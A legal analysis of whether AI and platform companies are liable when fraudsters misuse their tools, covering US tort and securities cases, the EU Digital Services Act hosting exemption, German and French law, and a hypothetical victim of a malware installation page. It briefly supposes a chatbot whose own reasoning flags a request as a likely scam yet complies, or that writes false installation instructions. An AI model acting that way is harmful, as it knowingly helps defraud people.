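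These criticisms seem largely right. If a person would have noticed something at a glance, that is good evidence that Meta should have known about it, which is the usual test for negligence, but much weaker evidence that Meta did know if no person looked. The theory about prompts is even broader, because a chatbot processes every word its users type. If processing counted as knowledge, an AI company would know about every fraud anyone described to its model.

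However, a company shouldn't be able to avoid knowledge by replacing its reviewers with software. A more sensible test would be what the software recorded. If a classifier scores an ad as almost certainly fraudulent and the company runs it anyway, a jury could fairly call that knowledge. If the classifier passed the ad as harmless, the company made only a mistake. A chatbot's logs might contain even better evidence, for example if the model's written reasoning described a request as a likely scam and the model then complied. Seeborg did not have to draw this distinction so early in the case, before anyone had seen Meta's records.

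His approach also creates a difficulty for victims. If an ad is so absurd that a quick look would reveal the fraud, Meta can question whether it was reasonable to believe it, as Tushnet notes. A convincing scam makes the victim's reliance easier to defend but the company's knowledge harder to prove.

### What the Supreme Court requires

Three recent Supreme Court decisions limit liability for helping wrongdoers. All three interpret federal law, so none controls what California requires for aiding and abetting fraud, but defendants will cite them.

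In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under the Antiterrorism Act. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS was using their services to recruit and raise money, and that their algorithms recommended its content. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It drew on the common law, under which an accomplice must be generally aware of his part in something wrongful and must knowingly and substantially assist the wrong itself. If the evidence of either knowledge or assistance is weak, the plaintiff needs stronger evidence of the other. The platforms had treated ISIS much like any other user, and the plaintiffs had identified no duty to cut off customers who misused the service.

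The plaintiffs also alleged something beyond passive hosting, that Google had reviewed and approved some ISIS videos for a program that shared advertising revenue. This claim also failed, partly because they did not say how much money was involved or what the videos contained. A scam victim who can produce a particular ad, the record of its approval and the bill for it would have a more specific case.

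In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), another unanimous decision, the US Supreme Court considered Mexico's suit alleging that seven American gun manufacturers supplied dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. A federal statute protects gun makers from most suits over criminals' use of guns, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had knowingly broken a gun law. It relied on the federal crime of aiding and abetting, which requires an affirmative act and an intent to help the crime succeed. An ordinary merchant who only knows that some fraction of customers will misuse a product does not meet that test.

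The court contrasted the gun makers with a mail-order pharmacy in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943). The pharmacy had sold one small-town doctor at least 300 times as much morphine as a typical physician bought. It offered him discounts, pressed him to buy and carried on despite warnings from law enforcement. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), criticises the decision on the gun makers for adding a common-law rule about failures to act to the industry's already extensive protection. More broadly, it warns that companies have little reason to prevent harm to others when the activity that causes it is profitable.

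The most recent decision came on 25 March 2026, the day after Seeborg's ruling on Meta's AI tools. In *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), record companies sued an internet provider whose subscribers were illegally sharing music. Over about two years, the record companies' monitoring firm had sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying the connections used. Cox disconnected only 32 subscribers for infringement, although it said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

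The US Supreme Court reversed. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox was not liable but objected to ruling out other theories of liability, such as common-law aiding and abetting. In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' copyright infringement.

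*Taamneh* is the greatest threat of the three to a fraud victim's claim, because the court based its test on the same common-law tradition that California follows. *Smith & Wesson* helps defendants mainly when they are accused of failing to act, since its intent requirement comes from criminal law. *Cox* should matter least, because the majority was reluctant to extend a form of liability that the Copyright Act does not mention, whereas California already recognises liability for aiding and abetting fraud.

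### A generic tool, a flagged account and an ignored complaint

Under these decisions, it matters exactly what the AI company knew and what it did next. Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot just as any other customer would. The company knows that some of its millions of users are criminals, but nothing connects it to this fraudster. It is in the same position as the ordinary merchant, and an aiding-and-abetting claim should fail.

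Suppose the company's software flags his account for likely fraud, and the account stays open. The company now knows something about a particular customer, though perhaps not what he will publish next week. Under *Cox*, continuing to serve him would not be enough for liability in a copyright case. But a chatbot company can inspect the prompts and the pages it hosts, while an internet provider has only a limited view of what its subscribers do. In a fraud case, much would depend on why the software flagged him. A record that he was building fake installers would help a victim far more than a suspicion of spam. If the company then offered him a discount to publish more pages, it would start to resemble the pharmacy.

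A complaint about the malicious page itself gives the company the most specific knowledge. If the company ignores it, a victim can argue that the company kept serving the page to visitors after learning what it was. The company will call this a mere failure to act, for which *Taamneh* requires strong evidence of both knowledge and help. The victim's argument seems stronger when the company's own model wrote the page, since the company then did more than leave a stranger's work online. But the complaint helps only people deceived after it arrived, and it doesn't prove that the company knew about a page that replaced the reported one.

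### Negligence

A victim who sues for negligence does not have to prove that the company actually knew about the fraud. She must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it did not take reasonable care, and that this caused a loss the law compensates.

Whether a company owes a duty depends heavily on whether it did harm or only failed to prevent it. People generally have to take reasonable care in what they do, but they don't have to protect strangers from criminals unless they have a special relationship, such as a hotel has with its guests. Seeborg held that the *Bouck* investors did not need a special relationship, because they alleged that Meta had done more than "sit idle" while fraudsters used its platforms. Their allegation that Meta's tools had generated part of the ads therefore helped to establish a duty, as well as overcoming Section 230. A company that only stored a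 page would have a much better defence.

The harder obstacle for most scam victims is the economic loss rule, which bars negligence claims for purely financial losses. Seeborg treated the rule as a way to keep tort claims from overriding contracts. He held that it did not apply because Meta's contract with its users did not require Meta to police its platforms. Eugene Volokh, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, thinks this is wrong. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court applied the rule to parties that had no contract.

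Volokh's objection is persuasive, and another judge in the same federal district has already used the rule against scam victims. In April 2025 Judge Jeffrey White dismissed a claim that Meta had negligently failed to warn Facebook users about fraudulent sellers, according to Courthouse News' *Meta remains on the hook in false advertising suit* (2025). The case was *Calise*, whose contract claims the Ninth Circuit had earlier sent back to the district court. One plaintiff had paid for a car engine assembly kit that never arrived.

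Causation is also difficult to prove, because a criminal's deliberate act came between the company's conduct and the loss. That act does not excuse the company if the risk of that kind of crime is what made its conduct careless, since the crime was then a foreseeable result. Public reports of earlier attacks are more useful in a negligence claim than in an aiding-and-abetting claim, because they can show that the company should have expected more attacks. The victim must also show that a reasonable precaution would have prevented her loss, which is hard if the fraudster could have moved to another host.

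### Contract and terms of service

Most platforms' terms forbid scams, and victims have often argued that this amounts to a promise to keep scams off the platform. In *Bouck*, Judge Seeborg read Meta's terms as obliging users not to post fraudulent ads. He thought the passages about Meta's own efforts against fraud expressed an aspiration and did not commit Meta to any particular step, so he dismissed the contract claim.

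White had reached the opposite conclusion in *Calise*. He held that Meta showed an intention to be legally bound when it said it would remove content that defrauds people and would "take appropriate action". The two rulings are hard to reconcile, but they suggest that a plaintiff should sue on the most definite sentence she can find rather than on a general ban on fraud.

Users whose Facebook accounts were hacked faced the same requirement. Judge William Orrick dismissed their case in January 2026 because they had not identified a promise that Meta had broken, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026). After they amended their allegations, a judge indicated that claims about Meta's failure to help them recover their accounts would probably go forward, Yuan's *Claims against Meta over account hacking likely to go forward* (2026) reported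 in July.

Even if a platform broke a promise to a user, the user may recover little. Online services commonly disclaim any guarantee of safety and cap what a user can recover, often based on the fees paid. Under a $100 cap, a user who lost $10,000 through a free service could recover at most $100. California does not let a company use a contract to avoid liability for its own fraud or wilful harm, but a victim who could prove either would have less need of a contract claim.

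### Why the courts dismissed *Bouck*, *Daigneau* and *Irving*

The *Bouck* investors lost in June because of the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 (SLUSA). In 1995 Congress had made it harder to bring federal class actions for securities fraud, so lawyers sued under state law instead. SLUSA blocked this by barring class actions under state law that allege a misrepresentation in connection with buying or selling a covered security, which includes shares listed on the main American exchanges.

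The investors argued that the ads had never mentioned China Liberal shares and had merely drawn them into WhatsApp groups. In *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Seeborg replied that the fake endorsements had made the groups look legitimate and so led to the purchases. He wrote that the investors were trying to "have it both ways". If the ads had mattered to their decision to buy, SLUSA applied, and if not, the claims failed anyway because the ads had not caused the loss. Goldman sees this as a common trap, in which the argument that gets a plaintiff around Section 230 ruins the rest of the case.

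Seeborg left the investors free to sue again under federal securities law or in another form that SLUSA allows. SLUSA does not bar an individual from suing only for his own loss, but a case against Meta could easily cost more than he lost. If the investors sued under federal securities law instead, they would have to show that Meta itself made the false statements, because private investors cannot sue for aiding and abetting under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud.

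In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court defined the maker of a statement as whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether to communicate it. Seth Oranburg, a law professor, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* (2026) that a platform might be the maker of an ad's statements if its AI determines the ad's final wording. No court had ruled on that question when he wrote in April. His argument is strongest for text that appears without the advertiser's approval, because an advertiser who reviews the text and can withdraw it seems to keep ultimate authority.

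On 17 July Orrick dismissed *Daigneau v. Meta* and *Irving v. Meta*, which concerned two other penny stocks, on the same ground. WilmerHale (2026), the law firm that represented Meta, said the rulings completed three consecutive victories in cases over these schemes. Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026) reported on 7 August that investors in two related cases, dismissed in a single order, had appealed. The description fits *Daigneau* and *Irving*, but it is unclear whether the *Bouck* investors have also appealed.

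American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* describes *Bouck* as heading into discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, but the June dismissal made that account out of date. American Banker also reports that the government obtained more than $200 million in civil forfeiture over the China Liberal scheme. If the Justice Department shares that money with victims, the investors, who allege losses of over $300 million, may have a better chance of recovering money from it than from Meta.

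### Ana's chances

SLUSA would not affect Ana, because she bought no shares. She could prove the underlying fraud fairly easily. The fraudsters wrote on the page that a command would install the real app, and the page's genuine address made it reasonable for her to believe them.

Her aiding-and-abetting claim would probably fail unless the company had a specific warning before her visit. A normal-looking installation guide is not ridiculous on its face, so Seeborg's reasoning about Meta's ads would not easily apply. Proof that a system recognised the command as malware would be much better evidence. The claim against the search engine looks even weaker, because the ad offered a real product and led to that product's real domain.

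A negligence claim is more promising if the model wrote the false instructions, because the company then did more than fail to stop a criminal. Ana's loss of her only copies of her photographs could also help, because the economic loss rule does not bar claims for property damage. But a court might not accept that digital files are property, or might compensate her for the files and not for the stolen money.

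Ana would then have to prove causation. The fraudsters that Trend Micro tracked had used GitLab Pages before they moved to Claude, so the company could argue that a stricter sharing feature would only have sent them elsewhere. Ana could answer that she trusted the page because of its address and would have left an unfamiliar site. Her browser history might support her, for example by showing that she had closed other download pages that day.

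Ana may not have a contract claim. She was looking for the chatbot's app and may never have opened an account or agreed to the company's terms. If she never agreed to them, she has no promise to enforce, although the company would also struggle to hold her to any liability cap in them.

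## When does the EU's hosting exemption protect an AI company?

If a fraudster wrote the page that deceived Ana, Section 230 could protect the chatbot company even after it ignored a report about the page. But under Article 6 of the DSA, the company would lose the EU's hosting exemption if it learned of the page and did not promptly remove it.

The exemption probably protects an AI company when a fraudster writes a page and publishes it through the company's sharing feature. It probably does not cover a false answer in a private conversation, because no user supplied that answer. The hardest case is a page that the model wrote and a fraudster published, and no EU court appears to have ruled on one.

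### The conditions of Article 6

The exemption covers only information that a user provided and asked the company to store, according to the final text of the DSA published by the Council of the European Union. A company can therefore be exempt for a customer's page but liable for text of its own that it displays above that page. Recital 18, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, excludes information that the provider itself supplied, including anything developed under its editorial responsibility. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret an EU law.

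The user must also have asked for the storage. A fraudster who presses "share" has clearly done so, but this condition matters more for material a company keeps for its own purposes, such as a log of its model's answers.

The host must also not know about the illegal content. When a claimant seeks compensation, the host can lose the exemption even without actual knowledge if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. But under Recital 22, a general awareness that people use the service for illegal content is not enough. Kaspersky's public warning about shared ChatGPT conversations would therefore not end the exemption, but an email from a security firm listing the addresses of malicious pages probably would.

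A host that learns of illegal content keeps the exemption if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the content or block access to it. The DSA does not set a number of hours. A court would probably expect a company to remove a page that installs malware faster than a disputed product review, since the malware is easier to verify and more dangerous.

Article 6 does not prevent national courts from ordering an exempt host to stop an infringement. Such an order could get a scam page taken down, but it would not give Ana her money back.

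Under another exception in Article 6, an online marketplace loses its exemption from consumer-law liability if it presents a trader's offer in a way that makes an average consumer think the marketplace is the seller. Ana could not use this exception because a shared chat is not a marketplace, even though the page's address made it look official. The exception could matter if a chatbot lets people buy from a shop without leaving the conversation.

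### Notices, voluntary checks and monitoring

Article 16 requires every host to provide an easy electronic way to report illegal content. It must let people explain why the content is illegal, give its exact address and, except for certain child-abuse offences, state their name and email. A notice gives the host knowledge of the content if it would let a diligent host recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A notice containing only the words "this is a scam" might fail that test, but one with details of which server a command contacts and what it downloads should pass, because the company can check them on an isolated computer.

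A notice gives a host knowledge only of the item it identifies. This limit helps fraudsters who keep publishing new pages, as the operators in Trend Micro's study did.

Article 8 prevents EU countries from closing that gap by requiring hosts to monitor everything they store, but it allows narrower duties. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), for example, the Court of Justice ruled that a national court could order a host to remove identical copies of a post the national court had found illegal, and some nearly identical ones. A court might be able to make a similar order covering one malicious command, but fraudsters can easily change a command.

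Checking pages voluntarily might make a company look less like a neutral host, but under Article 7 a host does not lose the exemption solely because it searches for illegal content diligently and in good faith. Anthropic could therefore scan shared chats for installation commands without losing the exemption for the other chats. Recital 22 lists a host's own investigations among the ways it can acquire knowledge, however, so once an employee confirms that a page is malicious, the company has to act to keep the exemption.

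The company's position is less clear if only software flags the page. Under Recital 22, automatic indexing and recommendations do not by themselves give a host specific knowledge. A security classifier's flag marking one page as malware is much more specific, and a claimant could reasonably argue that the company was then aware of facts that made the illegality apparent.

### When a host becomes too active

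A host can also lose the exemption by becoming too involved with the content. The leading case is *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), which combined two copyright disputes, as Brady and Larkin explain in *CJEU rules on liability of internet platforms for user uploads*. The music producer Frank Peterson sued over uploads to YouTube, and the publisher Elsevier sued Cyando, which ran the file-hosting service Uploaded.

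The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, distinguished a neutral host, whose conduct is merely technical, automatic and passive, from one whose active role gives it knowledge of or control over the content. According to the headnotes in IPPT (2021), an online collection of intellectual-property cases, an operator loses the exemption only if it knows of specific illegal acts. The case concerned an older directive, but the DSA kept the same basic rule. Mondaq's *Online platforms not expected to be a judge of online legality* argues that the court's comments on knowledge apply beyond copyright, and the wording of the DSA supports this.

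Recommending a video to people who may like it did not make YouTube an active host, but writing content is different from recommending it. In *Google France* (2010), the court treated help with drafting an advertiser's message as relevant to whether a host is neutral. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), it held that a marketplace could lose its neutral position by promoting sellers' offers or helping to improve their presentation. A tool such as Meta's Advantage+ Creative, which composes new sales copy, does more than either decision required to put a host's exemption at risk.

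Control over the text is enough for Meta to lose the exemption, even if nobody at the company knew what its tool had written. A company that trains a model and sets its safeguards has far more influence over the model's wording than YouTube has over a stranger's video. But influencing how a model generally behaves is not the same as controlling one sentence that a determined user gets it to produce. EU courts have not yet decided how much control a company can have over text its software writes on request and still keep the exemption.

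### Is a chatbot a host at all?

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hybrid of an online search engine and an online platform, and that both are kinds of hosting service. ChatGPT must store users' prompts to continue a conversation, so they consider prompting it an implied request for storage. Custom GPTs are an easier example, since their creators deliberately upload instructions and files for ChatGPT to keep.

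Their opponents focus on the model's output. Lorente and Gardhouse quote Hacker and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that users of large generative models request information but "can hardly be said to provide" it, because the model produces the text. Hacker and colleagues also argued that generating content departs further from neutrality than promoting it, the conduct at issue in the eBay case.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that a model's output does not meet the definition of hosted content. They want ChatGPT classified as a host mainly so that the DSA's public duties apply to it, not to protect OpenAI from lawsuits. Under Article 6, storing a user's question would exempt OpenAI from liability for the question but not for the answer. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) also classifies ChatGPT as a host, partly because it stores users'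 feedback, but this does not settle who provided the answer either. A court would therefore need to look at each feature separately.

A custom chatbot combines material supplied by its creator with replies generated by the model. The creator's instructions, files and links are information from a user, so the exemption should cover them until the company knows they are illegal. In the campaign of September 2026, a custom GPT sent people to a malicious page. If its creator supplied that link and the model only passed it on, OpenAI would have a good argument that the harmful information came from a user. The argument would be weaker if the model invented reassurances about the download.

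A shared chat raises much the same dispute over authorship here as under Section 230. The fraudster clearly provided the prompts, and the company could argue that he also "provided" the replies by choosing them and asking for them to be published. Although that argument is plausible when he dictated the false claim, it is strained when he supplied only an aim, because Recital 18 denies the exemption for information that the service provider itself supplied.

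Anthropic's notice that a user created an artifact could help the company more in Germany than in the United States. German courts ask whether a website operator has visibly adopted someone else's content as its own, judged from the viewpoint of a reasonable average user. A prominent label makes a court less likely to find adoption, but it would not help if the court decided that the content had been Anthropic's from the start.

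If the model wrote both a page's code and its false wording, the page raises the same difficulty as a shared chat. If the model only added fonts, buttons and layout around the fraudster's own text, it acted more like an ordinary website builder, and the exemption could well still apply.

A Munich copyright decision gives the company some support. According to the summary in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, the court held a language model's operators responsible for its output when the user had entered simple prompts, but accepted that control can pass to a user who provokes the output. A fraudster who carefully steers a model into writing a fake installation guide has much in common with that user. However, the decision concerned copyright rather than the hosting exemption, and an appeal is listed.

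The hosting exemption is hardest for the company to claim when the chatbot answers a user privately. If someone asks where to buy shoes and the chatbot recommends a fake shop, that person did not provide the recommendation or ask the company to store it for others to read. The company could argue that the information came from the fake shop's website, but the shop's owner is not a user who asked the company to host anything.

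### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026), dated 28 May, concerns answers of this kind. The claimants were a publishing group and its subsidiary. In January 2026, people who searched Google for the group's name and the German word for "scam" saw AI Overviews, summaries that Google's AI writes above the ordinary results. One overview began with "yes" and described the group as known for dubious business practices. The overviews said the group lured customers into subscriptions, kept demanding money after they had paid, and often changed its name.

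Google's AI had apparently mixed the publishers up with other companies. The overviews cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers. On 2 February the publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that address, so they used its online form. On 24 February Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had still produced a similar text.

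The court held that the overviews were Google's own statements. The AI had summarised the results in its own words, arranged them under its own headings and added advice. More importantly, it had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms, so Google was responsible for the result. Google was therefore not merely a host, and Article 6 did not protect it.

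Google relied on earlier decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, under which a search engine normally has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich judges thought the reasons for those decisions did not apply here. A search engine cannot easily check millions of strangers' pages, but Google could compare an overview with its sources. People also need search results to use the internet, but they can manage without a summary above them.

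Google also argued that users could follow the links and check for themselves. The court compared the overview to a magazine cover, which can be defamatory even if the article inside corrects it. The court was concerned that the publishers would otherwise have had no one to sue, because the websites had never made the false claims.

The reasoning is convincing for invented facts, but the case was favourable to the claimants. It would be harder to call an overview Google's own statement if it accurately quoted a fake shop's promises and attributed them to the shop. The court also suggested that a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, but it did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained. It acknowledged that Article 6 does not prevent injunctions, so its remarks on the exemption mattered less to the outcome than they would in a claim for compensation.

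Other German courts need not follow the ruling. Despite its title, the judgment granted only a preliminary injunction, and it rejected part of the publishers' application. According to Security Management, Google said that the decision was not yet final and that it would appeal. The official German text, LG München I (2026), lists no appeal court, but the database may not have been updated. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the ruling with a second German decision. It finds that the two courts approached AI answers differently but shared the principle that a provider is no longer a neutral intermediary once people would understand the output as the provider's own statement.

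The publishers wanted Google to stop harming their reputation, which German law protects directly. A person who sends money to a fake shop because an AI answer recommended it wants compensation for a financial loss. The Munich court's reasoning could remove the AI company's exemption in that case, but the person would still need a separate legal basis for claiming compensation.

### Russmedia and false advertisements

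A person whose identity a scammer has stolen may be able to avoid the hosting exemption by relying on data-protection law. *Data protection* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on its *Russmedia* judgment, describes such a case. In August 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace, falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services and including her photographs and telephone number. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but a higher court reversed the award because it considered the marketplace a mere host.

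The Court of Justice ruled on 2 December 2025 that the marketplace was a controller of the woman's data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a controller helps decide why and how someone's personal data are used, and is responsible for using them lawfully. The marketplace had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them and check that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent. It could not avoid these duties by relying on the hosting exemption.

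*Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025) explains why the court treated the marketplace as more than the advertiser's helper. The marketplace published the advertisements partly for its own commercial purposes, its terms allowed it to copy, modify and pass on their content, and it permitted anonymous advertising. The law firm Reed Smith thinks that platforms with narrower terms might escape this result. Some AI companies may find it difficult to narrow their terms because they use conversations to develop new models. Lorente and Gardhouse note that OpenAI's terms allow this unless the user opts out. The comparison with the marketplace is limited, however, because using a conversation for training is not the same as publishing it for profit.

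VISCHER's *ECJ Russmedia ruling the end of liability privilege for hosting providers* argues that the judgment does not end the hosting exemption. Woods similarly concludes that hosts keep the exemption for unlawful content outside data protection. She notes that the older directive expressly excluded data protection from its scope, whereas the DSA applies "without prejudice" to data-protection law. The court would probably reach the same result under the DSA's wording, but it has not yet said so.

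In impersonation scams, the platform's obligations depend heavily on whether the data are sensitive, a category that includes health, sex life, religion and political opinions. A fake dating profile with a real person's photographs closely resembles *Russmedia*. A fake investment advertisement with Andrew Forrest's face also uses his personal data, but endorsing a cryptocurrency reveals nothing sensitive about him. The platform might still have to answer for inaccurate or unlawful use of his data, even if it did not have to check every advertisement beforehand.

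Woods asks whether such advance checks could make a host look less neutral, so that it loses the exemption for other claims. Article 7 seems to resolve much of this concern, because it also protects measures that a host must take to comply with EU law, which includes the GDPR.

The obvious claimant in these cases is the person whose face or name the scammer used. The GDPR gives a right to compensation to "any person" harmed by a breach, so someone who lost money to the fake profile could also try to claim. Lawyers disagree about whether "any person" includes people whose own data the platform did not misuse. The argument would not help Ana, because the page she saw was an installation guide that did not impersonate an individual.

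### What a claimant must prove in Germany or France

A claimant who defeats the exemption still needs a claim under another EU law or national law (Recital 17), and her chances of success differ considerably between countries.

German law imposes liability for carelessness mainly when it damages particular interests. Section 823(1) of the Civil Code protects life, health, freedom, property and similar rights, but not a person's wealth as such, so a victim tricked out of €10,000 would usually need another basis for her claim. She could argue that the company broke a statute meant to protect people like her, such as the criminal law on fraud, or that it intentionally harmed her in a way that offends good morals. Both arguments would usually require intent. Under German law, someone who recognises that harm is likely and accepts it acts with intent, so a company that knowingly leaves a scam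 page online could be at risk, but one that only should have known about the page probably isn't.

The code also provides that giving advice or a recommendation does not by itself make a person liable for the consequences of following it, though a contract or tort can still create liability. Someone who relied on a chatbot's recommendation therefore faces a further obstacle even if a court follows the Munich ruling.

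French law is more open to claims by fraud victims. Under Articles 1240 and 1241 of the Civil Code, anyone whose fault causes damage must repair it, and carelessness counts as fault. The claimant must prove the fault, her loss and a sufficiently direct causal link, but the law does not generally exclude purely financial losses. If a precaution might have prevented the loss, a court can compensate her for the lost chance of avoiding it. A judge who thought that a better filter had a 50% chance of preventing a €10,000 loss could award €5,000.

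### Ana before and after a notice

Suppose Ana opens the page before anyone has reported it. If the fraudster wrote the false instructions, the company is a host with no knowledge of this page, so Article 6 should defeat her claim. The company had read about similar attacks, but that makes no difference.

If the model wrote the instructions, the victim has a reasonable argument that the exemption does not apply. In Germany she would probably still fail to recover the €10,000, because the company was at most careless. She might do better with the photographs, because German courts have treated deleting files as damage to the disk that held them. However, pictures that nobody can restore or sell may bring her little money. In France she could argue that the company was at fault for letting strangers publish unchecked installation commands months after Kaspersky's warning. The company would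 reply that Article 8 forbids a general duty to monitor. That reply is strong if the company acted only as a host, but weaker if the complaint concerns what its own model wrote.

Suppose a security researcher had reported the page's exact address through the company's form the previous Friday and explained that the command downloads a known password stealer. The company could have confirmed this quickly. If it left the page up until Tuesday, a court could well find that it had not acted expeditiously, in which case it would lose the exemption regardless of who wrote the page.

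In France, Ana would then have a good claim. Failing to remove a page after such a clear warning looks like a fault, and removal would have kept her from seeing it. In Germany, she would still have to prove intent before she could recover the money. Evidence that an employee read the report, understood it and did nothing would help her, but an unread report in a queue suggests carelessness rather than intent.

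The company's position would improve again if the fraudster had replaced the page over the weekend and Ana had opened the new one. Friday's notice would not give the company knowledge of the replacement, even if the two pages were almost identical.

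## What did courts decide when fraudsters used search ads and web hosts?

No reported case seems to match Ana's, so lawyers on both sides would argue from older cases about search ads and web hosts. Search companies usually won the ad cases because the advertisers had written the ads. One web host lost because it ignored repeated complaints about sites it could have shut down.

Only some of these cases involve fraud. *Goddard* and *Marshall's Locksmith* in the United States and *Google v ACCC* in Australia concern deceptive ads or listings. *Google France*, *DRS Logistics* and *Akanoc* are mainly trademark cases, and *Mon Cheri* is a copyright case. The difference matters in the United States because Section 230 does not shield platforms from intellectual property claims. A handbag maker may therefore be able to sue a web host for trademark infringement even when Section 230 bars a cheated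 customer's claim.

### Ringtones and locksmiths

Jenna Goddard clicked on a Google ad for a mobile subscription service that sold things like ringtones and sports scores. She entered her phone number on the advertiser's site, and charges for services she didn't want appeared on her phone bill. Google's policy required such advertisers to display their prices and cancellation terms, and she alleged that Google deliberately failed to enforce it.

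In *Goddard v. Google, Inc* (2008), Judge Jeremy Fogel of the Northern District of California dismissed Goddard's claims because Section 230 barred them. She had argued that Google broke the law by accepting "tainted" money from fraudsters, regardless of who wrote the ads. Fogel replied that she had lost money only because she clicked on an ad, so she was still suing Google for publishing it. He also held that neither Google's profit nor its knowledge of the fraud affected its immunity. But he let her amend her complaint in case she could show that Google had helped to create the ads.

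Goddard returned with an allegation about Google's Keyword Tool, which suggested search terms to advertisers. When an advertiser typed "ringtone", the tool suggested "free ringtone", allegedly more often than other phrases, even though the ringtone business was known for unauthorised charges. In *Goddard v. Google, Inc* (2009), Judge Fogel of the Northern District of California assumed that Google knew about the fraud but dismissed the case because the advertisers decided what to post. EFF, a digital-rights group, quotes his description of the tool's suggestions as "options that advertisers may adopt or reject at their discretion".

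*Goddard* is less helpful to companies with AI ad tools than it first appears. Fogel said that Google would clearly have lost its immunity if Goddard had supported her allegations of collaboration and control with specific facts. Her first complaint claimed that Google's staff helped customers draft ads, but it gave no details and her lawyers did not pursue the point, so Fogel never had to decide how much drafting help would end Google's immunity.

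The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a more creative piece of software in *Marshall's Locksmith Service Inc. v. Google, LLC* (2019). Fourteen locksmith companies sued Google, Microsoft and Yahoo over "scam" competitors posing as local businesses. The scammers ran hundreds or thousands of websites with false addresses or none, and used local phone numbers that led to distant call centres. The plaintiffs said that the search engines knowingly filled their results with these businesses so that honest locksmiths would have to buy ads to be seen.

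Chief Judge Merrick Garland easily found the search engines immune for showing the scammers' websites, even if the search engines knew the sites were false. The pins on the search engines' maps were harder to defend. Some scammers said only that they served the Washington area and gave a phone number with a 202 area code. The search engines then allegedly picked an arbitrary spot in the area, so customers saw a precise location that the scammers had never given.

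Garland held that the search engines were immune for these pins too, because the scammer's information limited where a pin could go and the software treated honest and dishonest locksmiths alike. The plaintiffs had weakened their case on the second point by alleging that scammers had "tricked Google". Garland reasoned that if the software could be tricked, it was applying the same method to everyone.

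Garland firmly rejected the search companies' suggestion at the hearing that they would be immune even if they entirely made up locksmiths' addresses. He did not decide when information derived from someone else's becomes the company's own. An AI company could cite the ruling on the pins to defend a chatbot that summarises a fake shop's website. If the chatbot invented a refund policy for the shop, the victim could cite Garland's rejection of immunity for invented addresses.

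### Whose ad is it?

Australian law offered Google no comparable immunity. It banned misleading conduct by companies in trade, even if they acted honestly and carefully, so the courts had to decide whether Google itself had misled anyone. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the consumer regulator, sued Google over ads that ran between 2005 and 2008. Some used "keyword insertion", which copied a user's search terms into the ad's headline. Someone who searched for the travel agency Harvey World Travel could see that name above a link to its rival STA Travel.

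The regulator won on appeal in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Google Inc* (2012), but the High Court, the country's highest, reversed that ruling in *Google Inc v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2013). All five judges held that Google had not created the ads and that ordinary users would have understood them as the advertisers' statements. The court said the advertiser's choices "wholly determined" the search engine's automated response, as quoted in Managing IP's *Google wins AdWords case in Australia High Court*. The Australian Government Solicitor (2013) notes that the help Google's staff gave advertisers was relevant, but the evidence did not show that the staff had chosen the keywords or written the ads.

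Google might have lost if the regulator had argued the case differently. The regulator accused Google only of misleading people directly, although the statute also covered those who aided a violation. The High Court of Australia also described a defence for businesses that publish other people's ads, but the defence applied only if they had no reason to suspect a problem. Google could have lost that defence by ignoring a complaint.

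*Google France and Google* (2010) arose after Louis Vuitton found that searches for its trademarks produced ads for sites selling imitations. Google let advertisers combine those trademarks with words such as "imitation" and "copy". French courts had held Google liable, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google did not "use" the trademarks when it stored them as keywords for paying customers. The advertisers did use them, and could infringe a trademark if ordinary users could not easily tell whose goods an ad was offering.

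The court also held that neither charging for ads nor matching keywords to users' searches disqualified Google from the hosting exemption in the directive that preceded the DSA. However, a role in drafting the ad's message or choosing the keywords was relevant, and the court left French judges to examine what Google had done. Advertisers at that time chose their own keywords and wrote their own text.

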